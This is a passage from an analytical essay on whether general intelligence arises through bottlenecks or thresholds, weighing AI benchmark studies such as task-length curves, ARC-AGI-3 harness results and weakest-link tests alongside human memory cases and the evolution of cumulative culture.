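*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in a tiny model that wrote imitation Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed suddenly from random fragments to real words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong think their continuous statistics rule out an artefact of scoring. But some of those statistics depend on whole words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. If accuracy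 on each letter rises from 70 to 90 per cent, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 17 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect this combination of smooth loss and a sudden rise in real words.

Small experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, and researchers can show that it caused a jump in the system they tested by changing one thing at a time. But these experiments cannot show how much of the progress of large models the mechanism explains. Okawa and colleagues compare their generator to a laboratory mouse, which can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot confirm them.

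### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on ordinary work, using written tasks from a US government database of occupations. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience of the work graded the answers, and an answer counts as a success if the grader thinks a manager would accept it without changes. The revised study analyses 60,845 gradings.

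Mertens and colleagues then plot the success rate against the time a person would need for the task, $T$. They fit the curve

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}T,$$

where $P$ is the chance of success and $\beta$ is the slope. Their estimate of $\beta$ is −0.27, which means that a task ten times as long has about a quarter lower odds of success. For METR's tasks, which are mostly in software and research, they calculate a slope of −1.08, which cuts the odds by two thirds. The difference is easier to see with two hypothetical models that each succeed at half of all ten-hour tasks.

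| Time a person needs | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 63% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 43% | 25% |

As models improve, the curve of success rate against task length shifts towards longer tasks. If the curve is steep, models quickly go from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks near the limit of their ability, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If it is flat, success rates rise together on tasks of all lengths, which they call a rising tide. Their data fit a rising tide, with newer models outperforming older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks. In several fields, including healthcare, task length made no clear difference to success.

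One result from Mertens and colleagues looks more like a wave. The length of task that leading models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But the curve of success rate against task length is flat, so a small improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. If the curve were four times as steep, the same improvement in the odds would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. In the first version of the study, which had fewer gradings and a slope of −0.31, the doubling time was 3.8 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, where the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

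The flat slope is compatible with the bottleneck view, even though a longer task should offer more chances for one weak step to ruin the whole. Mertens and colleagues model this by assuming that the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length $T$ as $T^{\gamma}$. The slope is then $-\gamma/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much an AI system's staying power varies for reasons other than length. The slope is −0.25 both when $\gamma$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 4 and when $\gamma$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 1. We therefore cannot tell from the curve whether the work is very varied and depends on fragile chains of steps, or hardly depends on such chains.

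The survey also leaves out work where a missing component would probably matter most. Each prompt contained all the information a model needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. No model had to learn from weeks of experience, manage files or go back and forth with colleagues. The results are therefore weak evidence about long-term memory storage, the leading candidate for a last bottleneck.

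### Smooth averages of sudden changes

Other measures of AI progress give conflicting impressions too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen steadily for two years. The best score was about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. But in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

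Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard maths problems, looks much more dramatic. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier was launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But flawed questions can't explain most of the gain. Even if 42 per cent of the original tier had been impossible to answer correctly, a 5 per cent score would have meant solving only about 9 per cent of the rest.

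The steady index and the rapid gain in mathematics are compatible. The index rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, over roughly the same period as the mathematics gain. If each point multiplied the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem by about 1.5, the score would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 98 per cent while the index rose steadily. Models tend to start solving problems of similar difficulty at about the same time. The index combines easier and harder tests, so some scores are usually midway through their rise while others have levelled off or hardly begun to rise.

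An average can rise smoothly even if every change behind it is abrupt. Suppose AI masters a hundred tasks over ten years, each in a single day, with the dates spread evenly. The average success rate rises by ten percentage points a year, and the curve doesn't show that AI mastered each task overnight, because its shape depends only on the dates. Baherwani and colleagues favour a similar explanation for loss, that it falls so smoothly in training because a model learns many small skills, each of them suddenly.

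The same average could come from gradual progress on every task. In the first version of the Mertens study, success on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50 to 65 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Models may have completely mastered another 15 per cent of those tasks or become 15 points more reliable at each one. To tell which happened, graders would have to see many attempts by the same model at the same task, but in this survey they saw only one.

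For the same reason, neither kind of curve can identify a bottleneck. The rapid rise in mathematics could have come either from gaining a missing ability or, if the problems were similarly difficult and the pass mark strict, from steady improvement in several abilities that can substitute for one another. The smooth rise of the index is consistent with hundreds of bottlenecks being removed at different times, or with there being none. Identifying a bottleneck requires changing one component while leaving the others alone, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they transplanted attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model.

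## Can strength offset weakness? Evidence from AI systems and people

If strength can offset weakness, a model that is good at coding but poor at using tools should do fairly well on tasks that need both. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this on 17 language models from 2024. It first measured seven capabilities separately: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use (such as browsing the web or running code) and long context (working with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens). It then tested seven pairs of these capabilities on tasks that require both. For example, a question about how Tokyo's rainfall has changed over the past ten years requires web browsing and analysis.

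Each component and each pair had 100 prompts, with the same proportions of easy, medium and hard ones. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, using three sample answers that experts had rated. The researchers then converted the average grades to a scale from 1 to 100. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts' grades.

In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two components differed by more than 3 points. Zhong and colleagues report that the combined score was below both components in 38 of these cases, and between the two but closer to the weaker in the other 20. (The scores in their own table give 37 and 21.) These four cases show the range:

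| Model | Weaker component | Stronger component | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tool use, 47.9 | Coding, 69.2 | 52.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Image recognition, 51.0 | Spanish, 68.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Image recognition, 56.8 | Reasoning, 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Coding, 69.7 | Long context, 74.7 | 58.2 |

The minimum rule predicts the first two rows fairly well. It can't explain the last two, where combined performance is lower than performance on the weakest component. Either the combined prompts were harder, or combining two abilities requires something that neither separate test measured.

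### Harder questions or a weak link?

The researchers tried to keep the difficulty constant, but a "hard" prompt about reading a chart may still be easier than a "hard" prompt that also requires drawing a conclusion from it. The models averaged 65.7 on single components and 58.7 on pairs. If harder prompts caused the whole difference, we should add 7 points to every combined score, and then 42 of the 58 would be closer to the stronger component or above both. That correction is too large, since a bottleneck would itself lower the combined scores. With a correction of 3 points, 43 of the 58 would still be closer to the weaker component or below it. The headline count depends heavily on how much harder the combined prompts were, which nobody has measured. The results also varied with the grader, as combined scores clustered slightly below the weaker component when GPT-4o graded the answers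 and slightly above it when Claude did.

Two of the pairs, Spanish with reasoning and Spanish with image recognition, avoid the problem. Their prompts are translations of English prompts, so they should be about as difficult as the originals. These pairs account for 25 of the 58 cases. Translating the reasoning prompts into Spanish lowered the 17 models' scores by only 1.6 points on average. Most of the models were better at Spanish than at reasoning, so their combined scores ended up near their reasoning scores. This is a real bottleneck, but an unsurprising one, because good Spanish doesn't help a model solve a logic puzzle.

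The results for tool use are more informative, although only the three Llama models have scores for tool use alone. Between the smallest and the largest, coding improved by 14 points, tool use by 6, and the two together by 5. If the components had counted equally, the combined score would have risen by about 10. The stronger component made little difference here, but three models from one family are not much evidence.

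Some models were much better than others at combining abilities. On the five pairs that don't involve tools, the combined scores of the three Reka models averaged about 7 points below the weaker component. The gap was 1.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.4 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was grading its own answers. Combining abilities may therefore be a separate skill, which stronger models had largely acquired by 2024. If so, the weaker models' low combined scores partly reflect a missing component that the tests didn't list, like the linking fact in Rydel's theory.

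### Changing one ability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve single components in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each model, they had GPT-4o write separate sets of instructions for reasoning, image recognition and Spanish. The instructions included problem-solving strategies and errors to avoid, and GPT-4o refined them 100 times based on the model's results.

The instructions for reasoning raised Haiku's reasoning score by 2.9 points, but its score for image recognition, its weaker component, fell by 1.0. Its combined score, on tasks that needed both, fell by 3.5. The instructions for image recognition raised that component by 3.7 and lowered reasoning by 1.4, and the combined score rose by 4.6. Across both models, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker component in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original scores, and in the same direction as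 the stronger component in only 9, which is what chance would produce.

These results fit a bottleneck well, but they would also follow from a weighted sum in which image recognition matters most and Spanish least, whatever the model's strengths. The two explanations are hard to separate because image recognition was the weakest of the three components in both models and Spanish the strongest. Researchers would need a model with the opposite profile to tell them apart. The one exception among the 18 comes close. The instructions for image recognition raised Gemini's score on it from 56.8 to 63.0 and lowered its reasoning score from 63.3 to 59.9, which made reasoning the weaker component. The lower of the two scores therefore rose by 3.1 points, but the combined score did not rise.

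The instructions also affected abilities other than the ones they were named for. The Spanish instructions raised Gemini's image recognition by 5.1 points and slightly lowered its Spanish. Many of the changes are also small. If grades vary by about one point out of five from prompt to prompt, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 on the 100-point scale.

Working on a weak component can be worthwhile even when there is no bottleneck. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that finds the areas of a test where a model does badly. GPT-4o mini, for instance, correctly answered 75 per cent of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49 per cent of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. Training data aimed at a model's weak areas improved its accuracy in mathematics 2.5 times as much as general mathematical data did. But accuracy on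 that test is an average over separate questions, so the extra gain may only mean that a model has more room to improve where it is weak.

### Taking away a model's train of thought

ARC Prize's two tests of GPT-6 Astra differed only in the software around the model. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are all composite tasks. They come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it.

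The scoring is strict. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is a baseline from people who completed the level. Someone who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. Players must complete the levels in order, so a system that plays perfectly but always gets stuck on the third level scores 20 per cent.

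Scores on the benchmark rose quickly during 2026. The best score at its release in March was 0.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 20 per cent for Anthropic's Fable models. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which left it only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which preserved its reasoning and condensed its conversations. The Next Web points out that only the Standard score is comparable with Sol's 7.8 per cent.

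Astra's two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize published results for every level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 |

These results suggest that retention was the limiting component. Once Astra could retain its reasoning, it won nearly every game, so its exploration, reasoning and planning were evidently good enough for those games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

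The same change helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose only to 38.3 per cent. Something else was therefore limiting Sol, whereas for Astra the lack of retained reasoning seems to have been the last obstacle. The comparison is rough, because Astra's scores come from a different set of games. ARC Prize has also been inconsistent about which set is harder, describing the public games as easier in *ARC-AGI-3* and as harder in its testing policy.

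Even for Astra, retention wasn't a strict bottleneck, since it earned well over half the available score at maximum effort with notes alone. Its notes helped make up for the lost reasoning. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans. In one game, it recorded a plan as a short list of which mechanisms to extend or retract, and by how much.

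Comparing the two harnesses doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because some of the gain may come from condensing the conversation rather than from keeping the reasoning. Private reasoning also contains conclusions and half-finished plans, so a model that loses it has to redo that thinking as well as remember. OpenAI found that Sol spent less time thinking before each action when its reasoning was retained, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch every turn. ARC Prize runs each test only once, which makes it hard to say why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little.

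The squared scoring also makes the gap hard to interpret. A system that completes every level but takes 26 per cent more actions than the baseline scores 63 per cent, almost exactly what Astra got with the Standard harness. A system that plays 63 per cent of the games perfectly and fails the rest at the first level gets the same score, but only this second system would be missing something essential. ARC Prize has observed that leading models generally play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand it, so failure to understand probably explains more of the gap than wasted moves do.

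Researchers also disagree about which condition is the normal one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained from one step to the next. If that is the normal condition, the Provider Adapter gives Astra no extra help, and the Standard harness removes something Astra learned to depend on. The 62.7 per cent would then show how well Astra performs after suddenly losing that reasoning, and a model trained with only its own notes might do better.

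An earlier test shows that the limiting component can differ from game to game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes harnesses that researchers designed around three of the public games. One of them raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of a fourth game, but left it at 0 on a fifth. In the fourth game, the model apparently lacked only a strategy, which the harness supplied. In the fifth, it lacked something else, or needed a different strategy. (Some of the intelligence in such a system comes from the people who designed the harness, which is why ARC Prize excludes these results from its official leaderboard.)

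### Growing up without memory for events

People can also lose one ability and keep others, and they have far longer to adapt than Astra did. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events. The damage occurred at birth in one, by the age of four in another and at nine in the third. None could give a reliable account of their day, find their way around familiar places or keep track of appointments. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low-average to average range.

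The three patients had learned what words mean and what the capital of France is, though they couldn't remember the lessons. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues suggested that the areas around the hippocampus, which were largely intact, can store facts by themselves. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola replied that the patients may have kept a little memory for events and used it to build up knowledge over many years. Both explanations are compatible with the compensatory view, whether a different component stored the facts or the damaged one built up the knowledge slowly.

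The deficit was severe but not total. Scans showed that each hippocampus was roughly half its normal size, and the three could clearly store new facts somehow, so they are a poor comparison for a language model whose weights never change after training. The deficit also meant that even as teenagers and young adults they couldn't safely be left alone.

A man known as H.M. came closer to losing an ability completely. In 1953, when he was 27, surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, along with neighbouring tissue, to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ was slightly higher after the operation than before it. He improved from day to day at tracing a shape in a mirror, although he never remembered having practised. But he learned very few new facts in the 55 years he lived after the operation, and he always needed someone to look after him.

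H.M.'s poor memory was not a bottleneck for his IQ, because intelligence tests hardly require anyone to store new information for more than a few minutes. It did severely limit his ability to live independently. The three young people kept more brain tissue than he did, and their damage occurred earlier in life, so we can't tell from their cases whether early practice or the surviving tissue explains the difference.

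### Does working memory limit reasoning?

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the running total in a sum. People with more of it tend to reason better. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported correlations between 0.80 and 0.90 for working memory and reasoning, from four studies with more than 2,000 participants in total. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues found that working memory's average correlation with general ability was just under 0.5. Michael Kane and colleagues replied that the figure is about 0.7 if each ability is measured with several tests.

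Even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't prove that working memory limits reasoning, because both might depend on the control of attention, as process overlap theory suggests. A better test is to fill people's working memory and see whether their reasoning suffers. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch did this in the 1970s by asking people to remember digits while judging whether statements like "A follows B" correctly described a pair of letters. In a later version, people repeated up to eight digits aloud, about as many as most can manage. They took around 50 per cent longer to judge the statements but still got only about 5 per cent wrong.

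For easy reasoning, people made up for a shortage of working memory by taking more time, but harder reasoning can break down. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues showed experienced volunteers graphs in which several variables affected one another. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five the volunteers did no better than chance. The graphs displayed the data, so the difficulty was more in considering all the relationships together than in remembering the data. This limit counts as a constraint here, although a statistician could get around it with a computer.

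Training experiments could test whether working memory is a bottleneck for reasoning, since they try to change it directly. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 145 comparisons in 2016 and found that people who practise working-memory tasks get better at similar tasks, with no convincing improvement in reasoning. But the training may not have enlarged working memory, in which case the result doesn't count against a bottleneck. In the late 1970s a student known as S.F. practised remembering digits for about 230 hours and increased his limit from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and grouped the digits into race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six, because he had learned to use his long-term memory in place of his working memory, with a method that worked only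 for numbers.

Brain injuries can also affect a single part of working memory. After a stroke, an Italian woman known as P.V. could repeat only two or three digits that she had just heard. She understood most ordinary conversation and learned pairs of familiar words as well as other people did. But in a 1988 study, she heard Russian words paired with their Italian translations and had learned none of them after ten attempts, while the comparison group learned them without much trouble. She could use meaning to learn familiar words, but the unfamiliar words had no meaning for her, so she had to remember their sound, which she couldn't do.

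### Which weaknesses were offset?

The cases differ in how much of the weak component was left, and in what made up for it.

| Weak component | How much was left | What made up for it | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for events, after early damage | Some | Years of schooling and surviving brain areas | Living independently |
| New long-term memories, H.M. | Almost none | Physical practice, for motor skills only | New facts, and living independently |
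| Memory for sounds just heard, P.V. | Two or three items | Meaning | New words |
| Working memory, in healthy people | A normal amount, partly occupied | Extra time | Relationships among four or five variables |
| Private reasoning, GPT-6 Astra | The model's own notes | Compact notes and more reasoning | 36 points of the score at maximum effort, at 1.5 times the cost |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 | Weak | Coding and reasoning, but only a little | Most tasks that need tools |

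People and models did best when they retained some of the component, but this does not fully explain the results. P.V. could still hold two or three digits in memory, yet this did not help with learning Russian words.

Whether a task allows more time or another try seems to matter more. A child who forgets today's lesson can hear the same fact again next week, and someone with eight digits to remember can take longer over a puzzle. Other tasks have to succeed at a particular moment. P.V. had to catch the sound of a new word before it faded, and Halford's volunteers had to consider five variables at once. Image recognition in the 2024 models may have been similar. If a model misreads a number in a chart and never rechecks it, better reasoning only leads it more reliably to the wrong answer.

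If that is right, no single compensability exponent fits every component. The exponent would be fairly high for memory of facts, because repetition, notes and other people can partly make up for a poor memory, and strongly negative for perception when there is only one chance to look. It would also depend on the task, since a poor memory is much easier to compensate for in an open-book exam than in a conversation.

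## Did human intelligence cross a threshold?

Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so threshold arguments about AI often use human evolution as evidence. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, yet no chimpanzee has ever written a sentence or planted a crop. A fairly modest change in the brain seems to have come with an enormous change in ability.

Researchers explain this in three ways. Some credit a decisive addition, such as a mutation or a new mental ability that our ancestors gained and other apes lack. Others think that several abilities, each present to some degree in other animals, were together sufficient once one species had enough of all of them. The rest believe that the abilities of apes expanded gradually and that culture amplified the effects.

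Only the joint-sufficiency account is a bottleneck model. If general intelligence is a single property that a mind either has or lacks, there are no components to combine, so we could not learn from its sudden appearance whether a good memory can offset poor planning.

### Is generality all-or-nothing?

Thane Ruthenis argues for such a property in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the danger of advanced AI. His main analogy is Turing-completeness, a computing system's ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A Turing-complete system can simulate every other such system, but one that falls slightly short cannot. Ruthenis thinks people can likewise model anything that has a mathematical description, with pen and paper if necessary. They do this by compressing details into new concepts, as a chess player thinks of a long series of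 moves as one strategy.

He doesn't expect behaviour to change as soon as the property appears. The new mechanism may control very little of what a mind does at first, and he points out that people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. This makes his claim hard to test, because he concedes that a weak general intelligence would look much like a large collection of specialised skills. Even success at a new game might not distinguish the two, since the game could resemble familiar ones. On this view, GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles are compatible with either.

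The commenter cfoster0 objects that Turing-completeness requires very little. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, yet it can carry out any computation. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers passed this threshold decades ago. Programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways, with no leap to general intelligence. If the same is true of minds, other animals may have crossed the threshold long before us. cfoster0 thinks people pulled ahead because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts.

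Ruthenis answers that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which he describes as a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. If you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game. He thinks an animal has to learn the value of new things by trying them. He adds that the algorithm is useful only to a mind with a complicated model of the world and many rules of thumb, which would explain why early AI researchers didn't find it.

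This answer preserves the claim that there is a threshold but weakens the analogy. Abilities that depend on an all-or-nothing prerequisite can still vary by degree. A car either has an engine or doesn't, but cars with engines differ greatly in speed. If a planner also needs a rich model of the world, it depends on a property that varies by degree, so his revised position is closer to joint sufficiency than to a single binary property.

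He does offer one piece of evidence from animals. If no general property existed, he would expect some species to succeed by means people could never understand, and he knows of none. But we could easily overlook a plan we didn't understand. cfoster0 also replies that animals and the rest of nature were once just as mysterious to people, who came to understand them by pooling observations over many generations.

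### More capacity of the same kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reject theories that a single new ability set humans apart, which they call "silver bullets". They note that psychologists have proposed many such abilities, including imitation, recursive grammar and reasoning about other minds, and these cannot all be the decisive one. They also reject a patchwork of separate adaptations, because anyone can explain a human skill after the fact by adding another adaptation. They propose that genetic changes increased the density of neurons in the human cortex, which let the whole brain store more information and pass more of it between its systems.

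The theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at skills thought to be uniquely human and do worse than humans on very basic tasks, and much of the evidence fits. In one experiment, subjects found food by tipping over the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys took about 3,500 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, chimpanzees 2,200 and children aged three to five about 200. In another study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first two stages of opening a puzzle box, but only children copied all three. Researchers taught a bonobo and a child to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2.

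Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how more of the same capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Nobody can notice the repetition in the sequence ABAB after seeing only AB or ABA. Likewise, "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" compares two separate pairs, so a learner has to consider four things at once. The number of possible comparisons between separate pairs goes from zero to three when memory grows from three items to four:

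| Items held in mind | Pairs | Comparisons between two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 45 |

They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program capable of generating a sequence. For very short sequences, generally no program was shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Rules became worth finding once the model could use more than four or five items.

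Computer scientists have proved a related result. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than $\log(\log n)$ with the length $n$ of its input, it can recognise only patterns that require a fixed amount of memory. It cannot check, for instance, whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match. The theorem is about how memory grows with the input, so it is only an analogy for a brain of fixed size.

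This account therefore combines gradual growth with a viability threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi call memory for sets and sequences a bottleneck for many kinds of reasoning, but symbols can help get around it. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could compare one relation with another, which apes without such training usually fail to do. A token represents a whole relation as a single item, which leaves less to hold in memory.

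The evidence about causes is weaker. Children in these experiments already have language and practice at following adults' instructions, so the trial counts don't measure capacity alone. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five numerals shown briefly about as well as people could. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure and that researchers still need to test whether it causes the differences in reasoning.

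Continuity between species also does not rule out a more specific change. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and people, finds a continuum in the region's functions, but also a very large expansion of its frontmost part in humans, accompanied by more abstract thinking. Evidence from more distant species fits joint sufficiency fairly well. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, elephants, whales and some birds independently evolved many of the same abilities as apes, and human intelligence comes from combining and enhancing abilities found in other vertebrates. If those abilities are that common, the rare event may have been one species developing enough of all of them.

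### When culture starts to accumulate

A small difference between individuals could have a large effect once people build on one another's work. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) attributes human achievements much more to the sharing of information in communities than to innate brainpower. Many animals learn from one another, but there is little evidence that their techniques improve from generation to generation as human ones do.

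*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates how this might begin. The simulated group starts with two cultural traits, such as simple techniques. At each step, it invents one of ten basic traits from scratch, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. The researchers set the probability of each event and ran the simulation for 5,000 events. Traits vary in usefulness, and more useful ones are less likely to be lost. The chance of loss stands in for copying fidelity, because traits last exponentially longer when people copy them more accurately.

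Small improvements in copying fidelity were enough to start cumulative culture. The rates of combination and modification mattered less, and invention from scratch seemed unimportant. In this model, inventiveness can't make up for poor copying, because a group that keeps losing its techniques has little to combine or improve.

A stripped-down version shows why a small change can matter so much. Suppose every event either adds one trait or removes one, and ignore the limits on which traits can be combined. After 5,000 events, the average group has roughly this many traits:

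| Chance that an event is a loss | Number of traits |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 55% | 4 or 5 |
| 50% | 56 |
| 45% | 500 |
| 40% | 1,000 |

Above 50 per cent, losses keep the group at a handful of traits no matter how much time passes, while below it culture grows indefinitely. The threshold depends on the balance between gains and losses across the whole group, so the group can cross it without any individual acquiring a new mental ability.

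In the main version of Lewis and Laland's model, the four probabilities add up to one, so a lower chance of loss automatically means more gains. This could exaggerate the importance of fidelity, but they got broadly similar results in simulations where the rates varied independently. More generally, fidelity may not be a single quantity. *Culture without copying or selection* points out that it may depend on what people are copying. For example, a tune may survive many rounds of copying that would ruin a recipe.

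Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers passed on ways of making paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. The products were more likely to improve along the chain when people could teach or talk to one another. Designs could improve without anyone understanding why they worked, as long as people copied the successful ones.

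Fidelity depends on memory, imitation, teaching and language, which can partly compensate for one another. For example, a patient teacher can make up for a pupil's poor memory. Human culture may therefore have taken off at a threshold even though the underlying abilities improved gradually and could substitute for one another, as roads and railways did in the example of the towns.

Starting conditions matter too. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brain size and social learning evolve together. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 per cent accurate. If most individuals instead began by learning alone, which is more plausible, copying had to be almost perfect. The researchers admit that their assumptions were biased against social learning, so the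 exact figures mean little. But one would expect this dependence on the starting point near a tipping point, and it could help explain why cumulative culture is so rare.

### A revolution or a slow accumulation?

If a single mutation made people fully modern, signs of modern behaviour should appear together soon afterwards. The archaeologist Richard Klein thinks they appeared together around 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and attributes the change to a favourable mutation that affected the brain.

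In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied with a review called *The Revolution That Wasn't*. They argued that the revolution seemed sudden because archaeologists relied too much on sites in Europe, where modern humans arrived late. In Africa, bone tools, blades, pigments, fishing and long-distance trade appeared tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, they held that modern culture accumulated gradually in Africa from about 200,000 to 150,000 years ago.

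Later discoveries have mostly favoured McBrearty and Brooks. *Characterizing the Late Pleistocene MSA Lithic Technology of Sibudu, KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* lists engraved ochre and eggshell, personal ornaments and heat-treated stone that are older than expected. Change was also uneven across Africa. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* notes that people at Mieso in Ethiopia kept making older types of tool for around 60,000 years after newer ones appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa.

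Evidence from Neanderthals is even harder for Klein to explain. According to *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities*, they were fishing, fixing stone tools to handles, wearing eagle talons and burying their dead at roughly the time people in Africa developed similar habits. A late mutation confined to our species cannot account for these habits in Neanderthals.

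The African record isn't smooth, though. Through most of prehistory, technology changed little for hundreds of thousands of years after each innovation. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the point when innovations began to build on one another to about 100,000 years ago. By then anatomically modern people had existed for around 100,000 years. The delay counts against the view that the anatomical change brought modern behaviour with it. It fits Lewis and Laland's model better, because in that model gains can overtake losses without any change in the brain at that date.

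Some bursts of innovation may have had outside causes. *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change* (Ziegler, Simon and colleagues, 2013) found that major innovations in South Africa coincided with rapid shifts towards a wetter climate. The wetter climate could have supported more people, who would have had more ideas to copy and combine.

The scattered dates are strong evidence against a single late mutation, but weaker evidence about joint sufficiency. Making a necklace requires memory, planning, manual skill and probably some interest in what other people think, so the date of a necklace doesn't show when any of these components became good enough.

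Abilities may also exist long before people put them to a particular use. Hunter-gatherers in Central Europe carved sequences of signs more than 40,000 years ago. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that these sequences required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia some 35,000 years later. People apparently had this capacity long before they had the temples and accountants that used protocuneiform.

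### What evolution selected for

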